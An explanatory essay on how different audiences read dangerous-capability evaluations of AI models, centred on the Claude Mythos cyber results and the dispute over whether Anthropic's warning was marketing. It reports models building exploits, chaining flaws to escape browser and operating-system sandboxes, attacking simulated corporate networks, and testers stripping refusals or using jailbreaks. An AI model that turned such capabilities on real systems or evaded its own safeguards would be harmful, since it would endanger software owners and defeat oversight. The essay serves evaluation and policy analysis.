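# How investors, regulators and customers read dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

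## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and who reads them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as exploiting flaws in software or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release and sometimes during training. They publish part of the results, usually in a system card, a report released with a new model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Government institutes and specialist firms also run such tests.

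Dangerous-capability evaluation grew out of commitments that AI companies wrote for themselves. These published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when they appear. METR, a research organisation that itself tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The earliest policy dates from September 2023. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must act, typically by tightening security or limiting use.

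Many people outside safety teams now read the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. An investor may see a score as proof of a strong product, a regulator may treat the same score as grounds for legal action, and a customer may take it as a sign of how well the model will do its job. Whether they can all be right depends on what the tests measure.

### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test that addresses the risk of a novice making a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind learned through practice, so it tests models for that skill. With the firm Gryphon Scientific, it wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about obscure practical points and failed procedures. OpenAI never published the questions, which helps keep the answers out of training data.

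The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do. It can include better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and the removal of refusals. OpenAI had trained Astra to decline some biology requests, and the model refused or only partly answered many of the 60 questions, so the test could not show whether it knew the full answers. OpenAI therefore reports two scores. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63 percent), and the total rises to 54 (90 percent) if every refusal and partial answer counts as a success.

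The pass mark was 80 percent, a baseline that OpenAI derived from the most common expert answer to each question. Astra fails under one scoring method and passes under the other, depending only on how the testers treat 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, instead drops refused questions from the total, which would give Astra roughly 86 percent for the same answers.

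The 80 percent mark is a stand-in for OpenAI's capability threshold, under which a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. No quiz measures that directly. OpenAI considered four tests together. Astra cleared the mark on three, but OpenAI suspects two of those three have become too easy to be very informative. It decided to keep its High-level safeguards in place. Safeguards limit what users can get from a model, through measures such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access. The published conclusion was that such models "should thus be precautionarily treated as High".

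A hurried reader can miss the difference between a precautionary classification and a confirmed one, because both name the same level. A developer makes a precautionary classification when it cannot rule out that a model belongs over a threshold, which is weaker than having evidence that it does. OpenAI made both kinds for Astra's cyber abilities within a month. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical", its top level. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

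Some developers publish risk reports in addition to the system cards they release with particular models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how much risk its models pose overall after safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. Companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, as does Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), so a hacking score could cross a threshold at one company when another company has no threshold for hacking.

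### Why testers look for the most a model can do

Dangerous-capability evaluations try to measure the most a model can do, whereas most product tests measure how well something works on average. The maximum matters because an attacker can discard many failed attempts and use the one that succeeds. Google says it tests conservatively because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment from OpenAI's framework. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

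That can confuse readers who have just seen 90 percent described as an upper bound. The 90 percent is the most Astra could have scored on those 60 questions in that set-up, while the lower bound applies to what someone might get the model to do with more time, money or ingenuity.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average from best-case performance. Measuring the average requires a large sample. When measuring the best case, testers may fairly help a model past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a server failure or a CAPTCHA.

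The results of a dangerous-capability evaluation can depend heavily on how much computing the model is allowed to use, and testers have no natural point at which to stop. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute ran seven models through two simulated cyberattacks, one of them a 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improved results by up to 59 percent. This required no special skill from the operator, and the researchers saw no plateau. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports the institute's advice always to consider a cyber result together with the computing budget behind it. The Decoder's account of the institute's work adds that too small a budget skews judgments of a model's economic value as well as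 its risk. Such a test can therefore mislead both investors and regulators.

A model's best performance is also a poor guide to its typical performance. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. Repeated attempts tend to produce this kind of gap. A buyer who wants the model to work consistently needs the average success rate.

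### Scores with and without safeguards

Testers can score a model without its safeguards (a pre-mitigation result) or with them (a post-mitigation result). In its framework, Google defines its thresholds by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". It then judges separately, before release, how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

Developers measure a model's capabilities without safeguards because safeguards can be bypassed or removed. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be able to remove the safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for these reports, that publishing only safeguarded scores makes a model look less dangerous than it might be after a jailbreak. *FUSE* (2026) notes that a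 developer can tune a filter to improve the safety score without changing the model's underlying capability.

Anthropic supplies one underlying model under two names. The public gets Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Claude Mythos 5, an upgrade to the much-disputed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 is far ahead on skills such as writing exploits. Anyone asking how good the model is at hacking has to specify which version they mean.

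Scores measured with safeguards on also depend on how hard testers try to get around the safeguards. In one internal run, Anthropic set the filters to block cyber requests outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks, but nobody tried to evade the filters (The Hacker News, 2026). An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests and got no harmful help. These results are decent evidence that the safeguards stop people who ask openly or copy known techniques, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a patient expert with a new one.

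### What investors, regulators and customers want to know

An investor wants to know whether the model will earn money and what liabilities come with it. A high score on a cyber evaluation bears on both. A model that can break into systems can also find flaws for their owners, who may pay for the service, but the same skill raises the chance of a lawsuit, a government order or an expensive delay. The score doesn't measure how much owners would pay or how likely those setbacks are. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most advanced systems are unusually hard to invest in responsibly, because uncertainty, liability and unequal information make one another worse. They note that some insurers have excluded AI-related harms altogether.

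A regulator needs to know whether a duty or power applies, which is closer to a yes-or-no question, and often the developer set the threshold. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. An official working under such a law may care less about the score than about whether the company then did what it had promised.

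Customers want a product that works, stays available and is safe to use. They can learn very little from dangerous-capability evaluations about reliability, which is how consistently a model does a task correctly in ordinary use. The evaluations are more relevant to availability, because a bad result triggers safeguards that can interrupt work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters cautiously, and they sometimes catch harmless requests. The company says that under 5 percent of sessions fall back to the older model, counting both justified and mistaken fallbacks. A marketing department may never notice, but a security team could lose the function it was paying for. Customers also carry legal risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that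 standards of care for deploying these systems remain unsettled, so a decision that looks sensible today may look negligent after something goes wrong.

### Three ways the readings diverge

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 hacking tasks, each requiring a working exploit against a moderately protected program. The testers use a version of the model that does not refuse and give it ten attempts per task. The model solves 12 of the 20 tasks at least once, and 50 of its 200 attempts succeed. With the product's safeguards switched on, and with nobody trying to get around them, it solves none. The company's threshold concerns well-protected systems, so the test does not settle whether the model has reached it. In the system card, the company reports all these figures, concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and says it will treat the model as if it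 has.

Some of the disagreement over these results arises because readers have different, legitimate questions, and better reporting would not resolve it. An investor compares the 12 with the previous model's 3 and sees both a possible security business and growing legal exposure. A regulator checks whether "cannot rule out" triggers a duty under the statute. A bank that wants help reviewing its own code wants to know whether the filters will allow it. The investor might buy shares on the day the regulator opens a file and the bank decides to wait, and none of them need be mistaken.

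Honest misreadings, by contrast, are factual mistakes. The bank takes 12 out of 20 to mean that the model succeeds 60 percent of the time, when only a quarter of its attempts worked. The investor assumes that the product on sale has the skill that produced the score of 12. The official concludes from the score of zero that the model cannot hack. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the underlying error: without an account of how capabilities were elicited, a claim about them is really a claim about one testing configuration. Reporting four items from the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues would correct most of these mistakes, provided that people read them: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and both average and maximum performance.

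Strategic reinterpretation means presenting or reading the same result differently for different audiences to gain an advantage. The developer's sales team quotes the 12, while its lobbyists quote the zero. Its lawyers put "cannot rule out" into the prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, because a warning there may help the company if shareholders later sue. Readers can also reinterpret results strategically. A rival who wants the release delayed will quote the 12 without mentioning the safeguards, and an official who wants wider powers can treat a precaution as a finding.

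An honest misreading of a result and a strategic use of it can look the same from outside. One clue is that an honest reader changes the claim when given the missing fact, while a strategic one tends to switch to another figure that serves the same end. Quoting different numbers to different people is weak evidence of strategy, since the 12 and the zero are both true and answer different questions. Contradictory claims are stronger evidence, as when the developer tells buyers that its model has the skill and tells the regulator that it does not.

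## The dispute over Claude Mythos as advertisement or warning

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had turned many of them into working attacks. Anthropic let selected organisations use it to repair their software. Some critics called the announcement an advertisement. Others thought the warning was true and that Anthropic had given up money to issue it.

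A draft of the announcement had already leaked through a misconfigured publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic wrote in the draft that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The public therefore saw this warning before any of the results.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has 244 pages, about seven of which cover cyber tests. Most of the standard tests were too easy for the model. In Cybench, one of these tests, a player breaks into deliberately weak systems to retrieve hidden strings of text. Anthropic ran 35 of these challenges ten times each, and Mythos never failed. The company now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative.

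In CyberGym, a harder test, testers describe a known flaw in an open-source program in general terms and ask the model to reproduce it. Given one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos succeeded on 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

A test on the Firefox browser showed a much larger gap. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147, which the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed in the next version. Anthropic gave Mythos the crashes these flaws caused and asked it to build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something it should not. Here the exploit had to copy a secret file. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos did it 181 times and gained partial control another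 29 times. The system card lists 250 trials.

Two details in the system card affect how to interpret the 181. Anthropic ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that normally stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The 181 are successful attempts, almost all of which used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit just one, and only unreliably.

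Anthropic also started its models at about 7,000 points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the worst crash they could cause. At level 5, an attacker takes complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully up-to-date programs.

A model tested on known flaws may have read about them in training, so Carlini and colleagues had Mythos look for zero-days, flaws that nobody had previously reported. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies of it worked through them in that order. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either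 reported a flaw with a demonstration attack or stated that it had found none. Another copy then screened out trivial reports, and professional contractors checked the most severe ones before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

The search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer reported which range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but not the start. An attacker could choose a starting number so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the same number as both too low and too high. It would then write to an invalid memory address and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

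Anthropic also said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. This claim was partly extrapolated from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports held up equally well, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic had not yet reported how many findings it had validated.

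Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by the time of the announcement, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Anthropic can use it to prove later that it already had the document in April, but not that the flaw described in the document is serious.

### Who got the model, and why nobody else did

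Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold Mythos largely to the model's cyber skills. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require the decision. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most that Mythos could not only find complex flaws but also turn them into the components of an attack and assemble those into a complete one.

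Carlini and colleagues expected that models like Claude Mythos would eventually help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix bugs before they ship code. They were less confident about the transition, when attackers might benefit first. Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the bank JPMorganChase; the Linux Foundation; and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output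 tokens. The terms limited participants to security work. Anthropic monitored that work for misuse but did not block requests, because blocking would have hindered legitimate defenders.

Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs. It added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on June 2. A week later it released two successor models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models has the same date. US export controls cut off access to Mythos 5 for a time, according to the product history on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify.

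### The case that it was an advertisement

Sam Altman had an obvious interest in the matter because he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting the model while warning about its powers was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that has built a bomb and then announces that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison is wrong in one respect, because Anthropic was giving away $100 million of usage, not charging for it. But free credits are a common way to win customers, and these came with a list of prices for later use.

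Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands. Glasswing partly supports that complaint, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access to the best bug-finding model could help them against smaller competitors who had to wait.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a related charge about the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November. He called it "regulatory capture", which means a company getting rules that suit it and burden its competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside every frontier AI company. A large, well-funded developer can bear those costs more easily than a newcomer, and frightening test results make such rules easier to pass. But the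 charge fits other parts of the plan badly. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not shield AI companies from liability. A company seeking favorable rules would usually ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and limits its liability.

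Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to Anthropic's evidence. In a press article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf notes that Anthropic did not give a false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that aren't real) or compare Mythos with the automated security tools that companies already use. Both omissions matter to buyers. A tool that reports a thousand real flaws among a hundred thousand false alarms may be worse than useless. Khlaaf also argues that withholding the model helps Anthropic's safety-first image while it "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Another expert in the article, Ajder, disagreed and thought the claims "appear to be substantial".

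*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, also correctly points out that the system card contains no count of zero-days. The figure of "thousands" comes from the technical post and the Glasswing announcement.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised three technical objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. The first was that the sandbox was missing, which made the model's job much easier than a real attack. The second was that open-weight models, which anyone can download, can already do a fair amount of what Mythos did if someone simplifies the task for them. The third was that Mythos was only "incrementally better" than recent models, not a breakthrough. Marcus accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences, but he felt that "we were played" because the public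 had heard about an immediate threat.

When Fable 5 came out in June, Marcus thought that events had proved him right. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "Scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI cited "safety and security concerns", a phrase that kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) also mentions. It published larger and larger versions over the following months and the complete model that November. Marcus notes that Dario Amodei and two other people who later went to Anthropic helped write the original announcement.

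The parallel with OpenAI's earlier warning is historically fair, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest company that was worried about a model would also hold it back, build safeguards and release it later. Anthropic had announced that sequence in April, and the public version released in June passes cyber requests to an older model. Anthropic's warning was also easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic said that specific programs had security holes, which the owners of those programs could look for. OpenAI feared that people would misuse machine-written text, which is hard to measure in advance.

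### What outside testers found

The most useful independent test came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on its 32-step simulated break-in to a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

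The institute used a simulated network with no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The researchers conclude only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directs it and gives it access. They could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

Anthropic's system card includes similar findings from outside testers. Mythos completed a corporate network attack that would take an expert over ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current security updates.

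Some press coverage went well beyond this. Marcus cites a *New York Times* column in which Thomas Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. The institute tested Mythos on a simulated industrial control system, and the model failed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise, so the test didn't show what it could do with the industrial part.

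The outside results and Anthropic's own details are enough to judge most of the technical objections. Marcus was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test, and Anthropic had disclosed it. Carlini and colleagues describe another browser attack in which Mythos chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This shows that Mythos can do it, but a single case can't establish how often it would succeed against a complete browser.

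Whether the improvement was incremental depends on the skill. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport describes the rise in CyberGym scores from 66.6 to 83.1 percent as "solid incremental progress". That is a reasonable reading, although the failure rate also fell by about half. But CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Anthropic was mainly concerned with exploit-building, where successes in the Firefox test rose from two to 181. A moderate average gain can also matter a great deal in practice. In the British test, an average of six more steps out of 32 made the difference between never taking over the network and sometimes doing so.

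The evidence on general ability is more mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos improved faster than its earlier models had, but that the size of the jump varied considerably with the data and method.

Marcus's point about open-weight models remains unresolved. In its published results for the 32-step attack, the AI Security Institute compares Mythos only with other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Marcus also says that the open models had a simplified task. Confirming a flaw in a short stretch of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

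Carlini and colleagues partly answer Khlaaf's objection about false positives. Most of the flaws they describe involve errors in how programs use memory, which an existing tool can confirm automatically. They had found no false positives in their work on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and Mozilla had confirmed all 112 of the Firefox bugs that the older Opus 4.6 reported. Other kinds of flaw have no such automatic check. The 89 percent agreement rate can't substitute for one, because it measures agreement about severity, and the contractors saw reports that Anthropic had already sorted and screened. Anthropic also notes that automated testing had run one faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. This is a striking example, but not the systematic comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf asked for.

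Mozilla supplied the best confirmation from a software owner. TweakTown reports that early access to Mythos helped the company identify 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of Firefox before release, though Mozilla did not say how severe they were. Its technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla isn't neutral, because it works with Anthropic, but it knows its own code and had little reason to invent vulnerabilities in it.

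The core of the April warning was true. Mythos could find serious flaws that people and tools had missed for decades, and it was far better than its predecessor at exploiting them. The outside evidence doesn't establish how many of the "thousands" of flaws were serious, or whether well-defended organisations were in immediate danger.

### The case that the warning was costly

People who defend Anthropic's conduct point to what it gave up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings bring accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and replied that the company tries to put "prudence over profit".

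Anthropic bore real costs in the spring, but they are hard to estimate. For nine weeks it did not sell what it considered its best model to the general public. It also paid contractors to check bug reports and donated money to open-source groups. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that amount, because its own product costs less to supply than the list price. No one outside the company can say how many of the lost sales it recovered in June, or how many customers bought an older Claude model in the meantime.

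On November 30, Anthropic's Amodei announced several measures at once, and some news reports mixed them up. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens by wrongly describing this six-week training delay as a delay to a model's public release.

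The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed end. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it tested that model further. Amodei described these measures as "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

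The timing makes a simple publicity motive harder to believe. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The company already had the investors' money, and it was telling them that its next product would be late. (The shares rose about 7 percent that morning anyway.)

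The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run with better methods.

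The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, provided Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All of these figures come from one speculative model, and the AI Futures Project favours a much longer slowdown. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

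An estimate that the training delay gained the public two to three days is strong evidence against the claim that the delay was a large gain in safety. It is much weaker evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic, because it does not measure lost sales. A product that arrives six weeks late could lose customers even if the technology as a whole hardly slows down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

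Anthropic may also have given up little by delaying. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter answered that the company was also moving researchers to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, were leaving the teams that build models for safety and security work, after dozens of technical staff had already moved. These moves are better evidence than the pause that Anthropic gave something up, because those employees can't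 improve the next product while they do other work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds a less flattering version of the view. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. If the warnings were an advertisement, they weren't persuading the people who care most about safety. Nolan's article also describes how little credit Anthropic was getting from them. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

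### Why a claim can be both true and profitable

A truthful report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also describes a valuable product, because defenders will pay for the same skill that attackers want. Much of the argument over Claude Mythos assumes instead that Anthropic was either telling the truth or selling something. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the model's defensive value and its offensive danger to the same capabilities.

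Altman's remark could therefore be entirely right about the marketing without changing the facts, such as the existence of the OpenBSD flaw. A profit motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, and it can explain which facts the company stresses. Anthropic put "every major operating system and every major web browser" in the Glasswing announcement but mentioned the missing sandbox only in the system card.

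The costs are similarly limited as evidence, because they bear only on whether Anthropic was sincere, and a company can sincerely believe something false. Someone deciding whether to patch a server should care about the institute's results and Mozilla's bug count. Anthropic's motives matter more when nobody else can check its claims, as with the thousands of flaws it could not yet describe.

### The factual questions in dispute

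Quite a lot of the disagreement would disappear if both sides had the answers to a few questions.

- How many of the reported flaws are real and serious? In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company says that its first partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Khlaaf's question needs a different set of figures: how many reports the partners checked, and how many they rejected, for each type of flaw.
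- How many of them have the owners fixed? The argument for a head start depends on repairs, and a count of discoveries says nothing about those.
- What could an attacker already do without Mythos? To find out, someone would have to run open-weight models and ordinary security tools on the same complete programs, with the same budget and no hints.
- Does the skill work against an organisation that is fighting back? The AI Security Institute plans tests with monitoring and real-time response, which should show how far its April results carry over.
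- How much revenue did Anthropic forgo? The answer depends on how much demand it turned away, whether it had the computing capacity to meet that demand, and how many of those customers came back.
- Would Anthropic have trained and released its models on the same dates anyway? Its internal schedules would show this. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access", so they may be in a position to look.

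## What a voluntary warning tells a rational reader

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview did in testing. Economists have long studied what readers should conclude from such disclosures. Their answers depend mostly on whether anyone can check the claim and on who else is listening.

### Why silence usually looks bad

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

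The argument works only for claims that are easy to make and that buyers can check later. A statement of a diamond's weight meets both conditions, but buyers can't check a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world because nobody has defined "best". Grossman shows that when quality is too hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down.

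Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. This requires a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Readers of a system card rarely can, because they often don't know which internal tests the developer ran. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Readers of a launch announcement with a handful of benchmark scores can sensibly assume the same about the scores left out.

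Real people are less suspicious of silence than these buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers did not distrust silence enough unless they had repeated feedback.

If a developer doesn't publish a dangerous-capability result, such as a hacking score, a skeptical investor should suspect that the model is weak, and a skeptical regulator should suspect that it is dangerous.

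### One claim, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. A listener should believe such a claim only if the speaker has no reason to lie. Adding a second listener can change the speaker's incentives, so a public claim may be more or less believable than a private one.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is strong or weak at hacking, and outsiders do not. If the regulator thinks the model is strong, the developer loses 3. If investors think so, the developer gains 5 when the model really is strong, but only 2 when it is weak, because the product soon disappoints them. In private, the developer would tell investors that the model is strong and the regulator that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither should believe it. In public, it has to make the same claim to both. Claiming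 that the model is strong then brings a net gain of 2 if the claim is true and a net loss of 1 if it is false, so the developer does best by telling the truth, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect "mutual discipline".

If investors' opinion is worth 5 to the developer in both cases, the developer would always claim strength, and investors would learn nothing from the claim.

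Adding a second audience can also make a firm less honest with the first. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that can speak credibly to investors but would tell a potential competitor anything to keep it out of the market. The investors' presence keeps the firm's public statements honest if it cares most about raising money, and the competitor learns something too. But if the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out, investors can no longer trust what it says in public.

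A developer that could speak credibly in public may still prefer to be vague. Suppose that, without clear information, investors assume the model is strong and the regulator assumes it is weak. If the developer in the example stays vague, its payoff is 5 instead of 2 when its model is strong, and 2 instead of 0 when it is weak. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to avoid public statements, though it may still make meaningless ones in private.

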